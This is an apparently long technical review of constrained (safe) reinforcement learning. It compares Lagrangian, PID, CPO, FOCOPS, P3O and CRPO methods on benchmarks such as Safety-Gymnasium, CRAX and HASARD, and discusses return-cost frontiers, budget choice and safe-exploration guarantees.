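ORAC had almost no room for more risk, because its cost in the worst months averaged 703, even though its overall average was 90 units under budget. SAC-Lagrangian earned much more reward, but it exceeded the limit even on average. Much of the difference in reward between the two may therefore come from ORAC preparing for power cuts. The smaller difference in reward between ORAC and WCSAC is better evidence of unnecessary caution, since their costs were nearly the same.

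Showing that an agent is too cautious requires finding a policy that is equally safe and earns more reward. In Guarded Maze, the successful WCSAC runs found such a policy, which shows that the runs that got stuck were too cautious. COX-Q comes close to showing the same for the ORAC driver, since it finished the overtaking test without timing out and had 103 collisions and off-road incidents to ORAC's 100. Mani and colleagues report no such policy for the motionless hand, so it is unclear whether the hand was too cautious or a budget of 0.01 was too tight for the task.

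## How much reward does a tighter budget cost?

Whether a cautious agent gives up reward unnecessarily depends on the return-cost frontier, which is the highest return achievable at each level of cost. Spoor and colleagues estimated this frontier for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in a study revised in March 2026. In four tasks (Circle, Goal, Button and Push, all at level 1), the Point robot avoids hazards or boundaries. In the other four, a walking or running robot has a speed limit.

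### Building a frontier from fixed prices

To draw each frontier, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with λ held constant. They used 25 values of λ from about 0.1 to 10, each roughly a fifth higher than the last, and ten seeds per value. That makes 250 runs per task and 2,000 for the eight frontiers. Including the tests of automatic updates, the study took 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each and about 57,000 CPU core-hours.

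Each point shows the return and cost for one multiplier, averaged over the last 5% of training in each run and combined across ten seeds. The estimated frontier is a smoothed line through these points.

The slope of the frontier is the extra return the agent could gain if the budget allowed one more unit of cost. In the two-route example, the slope is 0.16 throughout. A small cut in the budget loses a lot of return where the frontier is steep and almost none where it is flat.

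In theory, training with a fixed λ ends where the slope of reward against cost equals λ, because beyond that point another unit of cost adds less than λ in reward. The multipliers in this study do not correspond as directly to slopes, because the experimenters also rescaled the policy gradient to make training less sensitive to the size of the rewards.

### Why 10 is mild in one task and severe in another

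Spoor and colleagues single out Circle, Button and Hopper as examples of three distinct patterns. In Circle, the robot earns reward for driving around a fixed point and incurs cost when it crosses a boundary. Agents with a fixed multiplier earned a return of 43 at a cost of 4. The frontier extends to costs of around 200, but return rises only to about 50, so an agent can earn most of the reward at low cost.

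In Button, return was close to zero at a cost of 11, between 5 and 6 at a cost of about 25, and roughly 30 at costs near or above 100. Return did not level off early, so each reduction in the budget lowered the reward the agent could earn.

Hopper, the one-legged robot with a speed limit, has a frontier on a different scale, with costs up to about 400 and returns up to about 2,000. A budget of 25 limits the agent to the lowest sixteenth of the cost range, while a budget of 400 allows almost all of it. Spoor and colleagues therefore tested the speed-limited tasks at budgets of 25 and 400, and the navigation tasks at 10 and 25.

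Cutting the budget from 25 to 10 reduced the return by a much larger percentage in Button and Push than in Circle. The best return among agents that met the budget fell by 6% in Circle (from 46.1 to 43.4), 91% in Button (from 5.4 to 0.5) and 89% in Push (from 5.5 to 0.6).

Most papers test only one budget, so their results don't show this difference. The usual budget of 25 also appears in the example code of *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of SafePO, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms. A method that does well at 25 in Circle has met a much easier constraint than one that does well at 25 in Button.

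Agents may also lose some return because learning is harder under a tight budget. *SafeDreamer* (2023) notes that Lagrangian methods without a model of the environment perform poorly at low cost limits, and attributes this to errors in the critic. An error of 5 in estimated cost is 20% of a budget of 25 but 50% of a budget of 10.

### Three ways to set λ, at two budgets

Spoor and colleagues then compared the best fixed multiplier for each budget with two automatic update rules, classic gradient ascent and PID control. Each entry below gives the average return, then the average cost, over the last 5% of training.

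| Task | Budget | Fixed λ | Classic update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
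| Push | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

At a budget of 10, the classic update met the constraint in all four tasks, and PID met it only in Circle. At a budget of 25, PID met it in three tasks and the classic update in only one, although the classic update never exceeded the budget by as much as 2. Testing only one of these budgets could therefore have made either rule look better. Neither rule was consistently better in the speed-limited tasks either.

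Return can be misleading on its own. In Goal with a budget of 10, PID's return was more than three times that of the classic update, but its cost was 27.5, nearly three times the limit. When the Goal budget was 25, all three methods exceeded it, two of them by only about 0.5.

In the first version of the study, from October 2025, agents with a fixed multiplier gained return gradually and cautiously during training. Agents with the classic update went through the familiar risk-taking stage, pursuing reward first and coming back towards the budget later. The study also measured how often cost exceeded the limit of 25 after an agent had first met it. PID reduced this rate from 45% to 17% in Circle and from 21% to 2% in Push, but in Button the rate was slightly higher with PID (27% against 24%). In Goal, the PID agents never met the limit.

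### How much does this count against PID?

The comparison used a single PID setting, with gains K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. The classic update's step size was 0.035, or 350 times K_I. With K_I at 0.0001, an agent that is 15 over budget adds only 0.0015 to the integral part of λ at each update. Raising that part by 1 would take about 670 updates, or 13 million steps, which is more than a third of the run.

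Ji and colleagues warn that too low a proportional gain makes the multiplier change slowly and harms performance. Tomilin and colleagues saw a similar effect in CRAX's Point Goal task, where cutting K_P from 10 to 1 raised PPO-PID's final cost from 25.1 to 28.3. (CRAX applies its gains to cost per step, so its gain values are on a different scale.) The failure in Goal therefore seems to come from a controller that was too weak, but it does show that PID needs tuning, as Spoor and colleagues also conclude.

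The fixed multipliers are also an imperfect reference. The multiplier chosen as optimal for a budget of 25 produced a cost of 4.8 in Circle, 14.1 in Button and 28.1 in Push. Smoothing blends each point with its neighbours, so a multiplier that appears to meet the budget on the smoothed curve may miss it in the actual runs. The classic update's higher return in Button at a budget of 25 is therefore not evidence that it beat the true optimum, especially since its cost was almost twice that of the fixed multiplier.

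Results also varied widely between seeds. In Circle with a budget of 25, the classic update's return averaged 41.8 with a standard deviation of 10.3. In Button with the same budget, PID's cost averaged 24.9 with a standard deviation of 8.4, so perhaps half of the ten agents were over budget even though the average was within it. The effect of the budget in Goal is far too large to be noise, but many of the smaller differences between rules could be noise.

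### Tightening hurts more than loosening helps

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues also tested this by training PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and the agents adjusted to each one. Lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. As with the two routes, an agent could mix the best policies for budgets of 15 and 35 in equal shares. Its cost would average at most 25, and its return would be halfway between theirs. Writing R(d) for the best return at budget d, this means:

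R(25) ≥ ½ R(15) + ½ R(35), and so R(25) − R(15) ≥ R(35) − R(25)

If the best returns at budgets of 15 and 35 are 10 and 16, the best return at a budget of 25 is at least 13. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 therefore lowers the best return by at least 3, while loosening it from 25 to 35 raises it by at most 3. These bounds apply to the best possible policies, and trained agents may fall short of those policies by different amounts at different budgets.

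CRAX also shows that the same budget can reduce reward more when the task is harder. At level 1 of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian met the budget of 25 and earned 6% less reward than ordinary PPO, whose cost was 100. At levels 2 and 3, which have more obstacles, it earned 44% and 73% less.

Not all of those losses come from the safety constraint. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, earned 73.3 at level 2 while staying within the budget, whereas ordinary PPO earned 30.0 there with no budget. In Humanoid Height at level 1, where ordinary PPO meets the budget anyway, PPO-Lagrangian earned only about half as much as PPO and used only 6.4 of the 25 units in its budget.

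A looser budget can even coincide with worse results. *OmniPiano* (2026) trains simulated hands to play the piano under a limit on the power their motors use. It tested two constrained methods, CPO and CUP, at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. CPO played less accurately at the two stricter limits, as expected, but CUP played least accurately at the loosest. Any policy that meets a limit of 43.2 also meets 144, so raising the limit cannot lower the best achievable accuracy. CUP's result must therefore come from training, though chance may account for some of it, with three seeds and 5 million steps per run. At the strictest limit, both methods still used more power than allowed at the end of training.

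### A frontier depends on the method that drew it

A measured frontier shows what one algorithm achieved, and a better algorithm may achieve more reward at the same cost. Spoor and colleagues repeated their Circle experiment with SAC, using 15 multipliers and five seeds, and got a frontier that had a different shape and was less favourable than PPO's. *SHAPO* (2026) made policy updates more pessimistic where the network's parameters are uncertain, which gave better combinations of return and cost than the unmodified algorithms across different starting values of λ. If agents trained with a budget of 25 are closer to the best possible policy for their budget than agents trained with a budget of 10, the steep loss of reward in Goal between those budgets is an upper estimate of the loss that the tighter budget makes unavoidable.

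An engineer can also draw a frontier without 250 runs by training a single policy that takes the budget as an input. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) trained such a policy, called UCP, in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*. Each training episode starts with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the policy receives the remaining budget at every step. A separate network outputs a multiplier for each starting budget. After training, an engineer can run the same policy at several budgets and measure how much return each increase adds.

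Changing UCP's budget made little difference to its return in most of the speed-limited tasks, but a clear difference in the navigation tasks. In a version with a separate budget for each kind of cost, the return also depended on which kinds were allowed, a difference that a single total budget hides. In CarGoal2, an agent with budgets of zero for hazards, touching vases and moving vases had a return of about −0.3. Raising only the budget for touching vases to 25 brought the return to 2.2, and raising only the budget for moving them brought it to 6.6. With a budget of 15 for each kind, the agent had a return of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. With 25 for hazards and for moving vases but zero for touching them, it had a return of 13.3 at a total cost of 19.3.

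### Should training aim below the required budget?

Automatic updates often finish slightly over the limit, so a designer who needs a cost of at most 25 might train with a budget of 24. The slope of the frontier shows how much return this margin would sacrifice. In Goal, the fixed-multiplier agents gained about 18 in return as cost rose from 8.5 to 25.5, or roughly 1.1 per unit of cost, so aiming one unit lower would sacrifice about 5% of the return. In Circle, the best agents at the two budgets differed by about 0.14 in return per unit of cost, so the same margin would sacrifice about 0.3%.

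A large safety margin can greatly reduce reward. In Goal, agents trained with the classic update at a budget of 10 would easily satisfy a cost limit of 25, but they earned a reward of only 6.6. Agents trained at 25 earned 22.8 and exceeded that limit by 0.5.

Setting the budget below the requirement doesn't help much if the controller does not track its budget. Lowering PID's budget in Goal from 25 to 10 reduced its cost only from 30.8 to 27.5, which is still above the required 25. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports that on the hardest level of a car-racing task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 55.8 against a budget of 25, with a return near zero. A stricter budget is unlikely to help such an agent until it has a better way to learn the task.

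A stricter constraint is easier to justify when individual episodes matter. In CarGoal1, Moghimi and Ávila Pires compared constraints on average cost with constraints on excess cost. All agents below had a budget of 25.

| Agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint on average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Constraint on excess, one policy for many budgets (UCP) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |
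| Constraint on excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

The ordinary agent's average cost was almost 6 units below the budget of 25, but it exceeded the budget in nearly three in ten episodes, which had an average cost of 48. Almost eliminating these episodes reduced return by 18%, while UCP removed about two-thirds of them and reduced return by 9%. Neither reduction in return would benefit a designer who cares only about average cost.

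## How do methods without a learned multiplier compare?

PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID adjust a multiplier on cost with each update. Several other methods weigh cost against reward in different ways. Many of them get more reward than PPO-Lagrangian but exceed the cost budget more often. Their ranking varies between benchmarks, and changing a single setting in the training software can reverse it.

### CPO: the best feasible step nearby

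CPO extends TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an older relative of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the paper that introduced CPO, adds the cost budget as a second limit. If π_k is the current policy, each update looks for a new policy π that solves:

maximise E[ A_r ]

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d, and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

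A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages, and KL measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The cost condition uses a forecast, which is the current cost plus the change estimated from the cost advantages. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), CPO makes these estimates entirely from the current policy's experience, so it does not have to try out each candidate policy.

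Solving this exactly is too hard when the policy is a neural network. CPO therefore uses linear approximations of return and cost near the current policy and a quadratic approximation of KL divergence, as *TRC* (2023) describes.

Suppose a policy has two adjustable parameters. Raising them by x and y would add 3x + 4y to the return and 10y to the cost, and the total step can be at most 0.5 long. The current cost is 23 and the budget is 25. The best step for reward alone is x = 0.3, y = 0.4, which adds 2.5 to the return but brings the cost to 27. CPO picks x = 0.46, y = 0.2, which adds about 2.2 to the return and brings the predicted cost to exactly 25. A multiplier of 0.27 would have produced the same step, but CPO computes a new multiplier for each update and then discards it.

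The forecast can be wrong. If the true rise in cost is 10y + 20y², the new policy has a cost of 25.8. The 2017 paper proves a limit on how far one update can exceed the budget. According to the paper, however, an update with the full theoretical guarantee would take steps too small to be practical, so CPO approximates that update.

### FOCOPS: a target for each action

FOCOPS starts from nearly the same problem and solves it in two stages. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) first works out the ideal new probability of each action, without asking whether the network can represent it:

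new probability ∝ old probability × exp( (A_r − λA_c) / T )

The temperature T controls how far the probabilities move. FOCOPS then trains the network towards the new probabilities, which avoids the large matrix inversion that CPO needs.

Suppose a robot is equally likely to cut across a hazard (A_r = 0.5, A_c = 4) or drive around it (A_r = −0.5, A_c = −4), and T is 1.5. The target probability of cutting across is 53% at λ = 0.1 and 40% at λ = 0.2.

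FOCOPS has a multiplier. *CSPO* describes FOCOPS as primal-dual, meaning that it adjusts the policy and the multiplier together, as PPO-Lagrangian does. It differs from PPO-Lagrangian in how it changes the policy.

### P3O: a charge for the excess only

An ordinary penalty charges the agent for every unit of cost, including the units that the budget allows. P3O charges only for the excess:

score = J_r − κ × max(0, J_c − d)

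This makes the weight κ much easier to choose. In the two-route example, taking the fast route more often adds 8 to the return for every 50 units of added cost. Below the budget, the added cost carries no penalty, so the robot should use the fast route more. Above the budget, the penalty outweighs the added return whenever κ exceeds 0.16. Any κ above 0.16 therefore gives the same best policy, which takes the fast route 30% of the time and has a cost of exactly 25. With an ordinary penalty, no weight would make that mix the only best policy.

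P3O still has to find a large enough κ. In the version Tomilin and colleagues used for CRAX, κ starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% after a violation, so it takes 49 increases in a row to reach 1.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) object in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such a penalty gives the agent no reason to be careful until it has broken the limit, and that the sudden change then disturbs training. Their method, IP3O, uses a smooth curve that begins to act just below the budget, and a setting called α determines how early. In the two-route example with a penalty weight of 1, the best policy would have a cost of 24.1 at α = 0.5 and 24.8 at α = 0.1.

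### CRPO and PPOCost: a switch and a fixed fine

CRPO has no multiplier. It updates the policy only to raise reward when the measured cost is within the limit, and only to lower cost when it is over. If the limit is 25, for example, the action that cuts across the hazard becomes more likely when the agent's cost is 24 and less likely when it is 26. This rule tends to hold cost near the limit, sometimes slightly above it.

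PPOCost is plain PPO with cost subtracted from reward at a fixed weight.

| Method | What sets the weight on cost | What carries over to the next update |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | A calculation from the current cost and its forecast change | Nothing |
| FOCOPS | A multiplier that follows violations | The multiplier |
| P3O | A coefficient that grows after violations and applies only to the excess | The coefficient |
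| CRPO | Whether cost is over the budget | Nothing |
| PPOCost | The designer | The same fixed weight |

### Safety Gym's surprise

In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on the 18 constrained Safety Gym environments. They trained each algorithm with three seeds and a budget of 25. The table gives normalised return, then normalised violation, with ordinary PPO scoring 1 on both.

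| Method | All 18 | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 / 0.026 | 0.348 / 0.054 | 0.373 / 0.004 | 0.0 / 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 / 0.018 | 0.565 / 0.014 | 0.374 / 0.022 | 0.054 / 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 / 0.593 | 1.005 / 0.353 | 0.794 / 0.361 | 0.552 / 1.065 |

CPO kept 78% of the return but removed only about two-fifths of PPO's excess cost. With the four-legged Doggo, it exceeded the budget by more than PPO did. The Lagrangian methods came close to the budget with every robot, but their Doggo agents earned almost no return. Unconstrained agents easily learned to walk and collect rewards with Doggo, so the difficulty lay in learning to walk and avoid hazards at the same time.

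These results contradicted the 2017 paper, which Joshua Achiam also co-wrote. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) summarises the earlier finding that CPO generally enforced constraints better than primal-dual optimisation without giving up much return. Ray and colleagues blame errors in CPO's approximations and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the earlier test tasks.

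The same approximations did less damage to the Lagrangian methods, perhaps because those methods correct for repeated errors. If CPO's forecast is too low by 0.8 at every update, cost stays about 0.8 over the budget, because nothing from one update affects the next. A Lagrange multiplier adds up those small violations and keeps rising until cost comes down.

The 2019 test differed from the earlier one, however, because Ray and colleagues left out a learned predictor of failures that the original CPO experiments had used to shape the cost signal. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that none of the results shows an algorithm's best possible performance.

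Later results support the idea that difficulty matters. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports costs after 10 million training steps with a budget of 25. CPO's average cost was within the budget in all six speed-limited tasks but over it in all eight navigation tasks, where it ranged from 29 to 49. TRPO-Lagrangian, the closest Lagrangian equivalent, also exceeded the budget in six of the eight navigation tasks. Its cost averaged 29 across all eight, compared with 40 for CPO. CPO still looks worse at enforcing the budget, though by less than the 2019 figures suggest.

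### Six methods in Doom

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy compared six methods on HASARD's Doom tasks, training each for 500 million steps with five seeds. One of them, PPOSauté, gives the policy its remaining budget as an input. The table shows reward, then cost, in two tasks with a budget of 5.

| Method | Remedy Rush 1 | Remedy Rush 3 | Collateral Damage 1 | Collateral Damage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
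| PPO | 50.8 / 52.4 | 53.2 / 68.3 | 78.6 / 41.1 | 34.9 / 84.4 |
| PPOCost | 28.2 / 6.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 68.7 / 24.0 | 3.9 / 1.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 36.4 / 5.3 | 8.0 / 9.7 | 29.1 / 5.6 | 12.2 / 5.3 |
| PPOSauté | 20.5 / 9.2 | 1.2 / 3.5 | 26.1 / 7.1 | 2.7 / 2.8 |
| PPO-PID | 38.2 / 4.9 | 13.5 / 5.1 | 43.3 / 5.0 | 14.5 / 5.0 |
| P3O | 37.9 / 4.8 | 14.3 / 4.2 | 46.5 / 6.0 | 13.6 / 4.1 |

The HASARD paper calls PPO-PID arguably the most effective method on its benchmark, because it stayed close to the cost budget and usually earned the most reward among the methods that did. P3O did almost as well. On Level 3 of Remedy Rush, it earned slightly more reward than PPO-PID at a lower cost, but on Level 1 of Collateral Damage, it earned more by exceeding the budget.

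PPOCost used a weight of 1 in every task, and its agents behaved recklessly in some tasks and did nothing in others. A separate test on Level 1 varied the weight. In Remedy Rush, average cost was 50 at a weight of 0.1, 23 at 0.5 and 6 at 1. At a weight of 2, both cost and reward were almost zero. The weight that would bring average cost to the budget of 5 therefore lies between 1, which is slightly too low, and 2, which stops the agent from playing.

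In Precipice Plunge, the cave task, raising the penalty weight from 0.5 to 1 cut the cost from 399 to 2, far below the budget of 50. This overshoot sacrificed little reward because taking the safe staircase earns nearly as much as leaping to the bottom. In the main comparison, PPOCost earned a reward of 238 on this task at a cost below 1, while ordinary PPO earned 243. A fixed penalty can match or beat the constrained methods when its weight happens to suit the task.

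### CRAX: 24 settings, ten seeds

CRAX, from June 2026, simulates physics on a graphics processor, which let Tomilin and colleagues make a much larger comparison. Their full set of experiments took two weeks on one chip, and they estimate it would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and seven safe methods on eight tasks, each with three levels. In each of the 24 settings, they trained every method for 500 million steps, with ten seeds and a budget of 25. In three tasks, the Point robot has to reach goals, circle inside a boundary or push a block. In two others, a humanoid must respect a speed limit or crouch under a low ceiling. In the remaining three, a two-legged walker has to step between hazards, a six-legged spider has to walk with some feet off the ground, and a jointed arm reaches for targets.

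A method wins a setting if it earns the most reward among the methods with an average cost below 25. The last column below applies a looser test to the same published averages to show how many failures were narrow.

| Method | Wins | Settings with cost below 25 | Settings with cost below 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| PPOCost | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 25% | 25% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% | 100% |
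| PPO-PID | 1 | 79% | 100% |
| P3O | 8 | 71% | 88% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% | 96% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% | 88% |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most cautious of the main contenders. It met the budget in every setting but one, where its cost was 25.3. But it won only twice, partly because it gave up a lot of reward on the harder levels. On Level 3 of Point Goal, it earned a reward of 7.0 at a cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56.0 at a cost of 23.5.

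Because the cut-off at 25 is strict, small differences in cost also decide some wins. On Level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned the highest reward of any method, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. CRPO's costs cluster around the limit, as expected from its switching rule, and seven of its ten failures exceeded the limit by less than 1.5.

The other three CRPO failures were larger, and they show that an agent can earn much more reward by modestly exceeding the cost budget. On Level 3 of the speed-limited humanoid task, CRPO earned a reward of 2,846 with a constraint cost of 36, while the best agent within the budget earned 903.

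P3O tends to favor reward over staying within the cost budget. It won the most settings, but it exceeded the budget at every level of Point Push and Point Circle, with costs as high as 29. Its win on Level 3 of the spider task means very little because no safe method had learned to walk. P3O came first among the safe methods there with a reward of 0.1, while ordinary PPO reached 15.6.

How FOCOPS trades reward against cost depends on the task. On Level 1 of Point Push, it stayed within the cost budget and earned a reward of 64.3, almost the same as PPO, whose cost was 228. In the spider, walker and speed-limited humanoid tasks, it barely learned to move at any level. Those nine settings all count towards the high share of settings in which it stayed within the budget.

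### Violations on the way

Tomilin and colleagues followed four methods through training on Level 1. P3O usually had the highest cumulative violation of the four, but it learned faster than PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID on five of the eight tasks. Its penalty grows slowly, which probably contributes to the violations because the agent can pursue reward almost freely until κ is high enough.

FOCOPS learned fastest of the four methods in the arm task, Point Goal and Point Push. All four noticeably exceeded the budget in Point Push and Point Circle. According to Tomilin and colleagues, the agent first had to discover which actions were unsafe in those two tasks.

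### Learning from camera images

In most of CRAX, the agent receives numerical readings of its own body and its surroundings. Tomilin and colleagues repeated the Level 1 tests with small camera images instead, using PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods learned anything useful, not even PPO.

On the three Point tasks, every method earned less reward when it used a camera mounted on the robot instead of numerical readings, and even less when it used an outside camera. With the outside camera, no agent learned to push the block. The constrained methods also had more trouble meeting the budget, so they lost reward without becoming safer.

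HASARD's agents also learn from images, with much more success. The tasks differ in many ways, including Doom's simpler controls, but it may also matter that HASARD's network keeps a memory of earlier frames, whereas CRAX's settings list a single frame as the observation. A single frame does not show how fast the robot is moving, which the agent needs to know to obey a speed limit or keep its balance.

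### How much of the ranking is tuning?

PPO's clip range, a setting unrelated to safety, limits how much each update can change an action's probability. Tomilin and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison, then tried other values in shorter runs on three Level 1 tasks, with three seeds. The table shows how reward changed when they lowered the clip range from 0.3 to 0.1. FOCOPS does not use this setting, so it has one score per task.

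| Method | Point Goal | Point Push | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 → 37.2 | 25.3 → 81.2 | 38.0 → 108.7 |
| PPO-PID | 34.0 → 37.3 | 31.4 → 81.4 | 48.8 → 94.6 |
| P3O | 34.3 → 37.4 | 34.0 → 82.1 | 28.9 → 116.4 |
| FOCOPS | 36.8 | 50.3 | 112.9 |

At 0.1, all three PPO-based methods overtook FOCOPS in Point Goal and Point Push, and P3O overtook it in the arm task, with costs below 26 throughout. These three tasks accounted for five of FOCOPS's six wins in the main comparison. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, reaching 71 in Point Push in longer runs, but the order of the methods on Level 1 depends on a setting unrelated to their safety mechanisms. Changing the settings that govern safety, such as how fast λ moves, generally affected reward less.

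Costs were much steadier than rewards. PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget on the two Point tasks under all but one of the settings tested. P3O was less dependable, and its cost reached 50 in the arm task with a lower learning rate. The finding that PPO-Lagrangian keeps to its budget is therefore more reliable than any finding about which method earns the most reward.

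Results also depend on the underlying algorithm. In Safety Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. On HASARD's Level 1, replacing PPO with TRPO cut the PID method's reward in Remedy Rush from 38.2 to 10.4 and raised its cost in Precipice Plunge from 44 to 299, about six times the budget.

Chance accounts for some of the remaining differences. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on Level 1 to see how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. The 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average score with three seeds and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it still extended about 30% either side with ten. Results from three seeds can also look more reliable than they are. In the arm task and Point Push, the first three runs happened to agree, and later runs widened the interval. This problem affects Safety Gym's averages over 18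 environments less than its results for any single task.

The methods' rankings can reverse between benchmarks. P3O won the most settings in CRAX, but its highest return in OmniSafe's eight navigation tasks was 1.6, in a task where PPO-Lagrangian earned 13.0. FOCOPS earned 228 in CRAX's speed-limited humanoid task, a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's reward, but in OmniSafe's version it earned 6,489 to PPO-Lagrangian's 6,624. OmniSafe trained its agents for a fiftieth as long, on different tasks and with different code, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

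Results can conflict even when papers share code. Hazra and colleagues adapted their eight constrained baselines from OmniSafe and report that FOCOPS struggled to find a feasible policy for two running robots, Ant and HalfCheetah. In OmniSafe's own results, FOCOPS had average costs of 15 and 2 on those robots, well within the same budget of 25. Hazra and colleagues also chose a different α for IP3O on each of their three main benchmarks. In Safety-Gymnasium they used 0.1, the least cautious of the three values, and IP3O earned high rewards but often exceeded the budget.

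## Can the risk-taking stage be avoided?

Agents trained with the methods compared so far learn about cost by incurring it. CPO predicts the cost of its next policy, and a PID controller's derivative term responds before cost reaches the budget, but both rely on data from unsafe steps the agent has already taken. An agent needs information from another source to keep every policy within the budget from the first episode.

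### Learning about a hazard by entering it

A Safety Gym robot can sense a hazard from a distance, but at the start of training its readings don't identify the hazard as something to avoid. It gets that information from the cost signal only after it enters the hazard. If one patch of floor in ten is hazardous and the robot can't distinguish it from the others, the robot has only a 35% chance of crossing ten new patches without an unsafe step. It could stay safe by not moving, but then it would never learn the task.

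In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider agents whose only safety information is a signal that a failure has just happened. They write that such an agent cannot avoid failing a few times.

A cost budget allows some risk-taking during training. With a budget of 25, an agent may spend 25 steps per episode in hazards and learn from them, and the guarantees below only limit each policy's expected cost to the budget. A robot that breaks when it falls needs a budget close to zero, so it can't learn this way.

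### What a guarantee requires

Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism*, prove a guarantee of this kind for problems with a finite list of states and actions. Their algorithm, DOPE+, needs a safe baseline policy from the start. It must know the baseline's expected cost, which has to be strictly below the budget. It does not need to know where each action leads. Training has four steps:

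1. DOPE+ runs the baseline policy for a set number of episodes and counts what follows each action in each state.
2. It raises its estimate of every action's cost by an allowance for what it has not yet learned. The allowance is larger for actions it has seldom tried.
3. It raises its estimates of reward too, which draws it towards those same actions.
4. It finds the policy with the highest raised reward whose raised cost is within the budget, runs it for one episode, and returns to step 2.

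With high probability, the allowance is large enough that no policy's true cost exceeds its raised cost, so any policy whose raised cost is within the budget also has a true cost within the budget. At first the allowance is so large that there may be no policy that passes this test, which is why step 1 is necessary. If the budget is 25 and the baseline has a cost of 10, the baseline passes once its allowance has shrunk to 15.

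Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theory requires this many baseline episodes:

H³S²A / (d − d_b)²

H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and d_b the baseline's cost. For 1,000-step episodes with 100 states, four actions, a budget of 25 and a baseline cost of 5, the formula gives 100 billion episodes. This is a worst case, and far fewer episodes might be enough in practice, but a simulated robot has many more than 100 states.

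After that phase, DOPE+ keeps every policy within the budget with high probability. Its regret, the total return it loses relative to the best feasible policy, grows over K episodes roughly in proportion to:

H^2.5 S √(AK) / (d − d_b)

Because of the square root, the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Learning is slower when the baseline's cost is close to the budget, since halving the gap doubles this bound and quadruples the length of the initial phase. The best earlier bound, for an algorithm called DOPE, had H³ in place of H^2.5, so the new bound is about ten times smaller for 100-step episodes.

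The experiment was tiny. It used a problem with three states and 30-step episodes, run five times for 200,000 episodes. Neither DOPE nor DOPE+ exceeded the budget, and DOPE+ lost less return.

### Rejecting risky actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues try to make failures rarer rather than eliminate them. Their method, conservative safety critics (CSC), trains a critic to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. Before the robot acts, the program uses the critic to check the proposed action and draws another if the estimated risk is too high.

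The critic is trained to overestimate risk. Training raises its estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions in the recorded experience, so an untried action looks more dangerous than a familiar one. This bias protects the robot but can also keep it from taking a good route.

The limit on estimated risk depends on recent failures:

limit = (1 − γ) × (allowed failure rate − failure rate in the last round)

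Suppose that γ is 0.99 and the robot is allowed to fail in 3% of episodes. If it failed in 1% of episodes in the last round, the limit is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. If it failed in 5%, the limit is negative, and no probability can meet it. The program draws up to 100 candidate actions from the policy and can choose only among them. If none meets the limit, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so the filter never stops the robot from acting.

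Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how far each update can move the policy, and they use a Lagrange multiplier to make the policy itself safer. They prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each update. One error term in that bound contains the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The bound may therefore be uninformative unless the other quantities in that term are very small or the critic's overestimate offsets the term.

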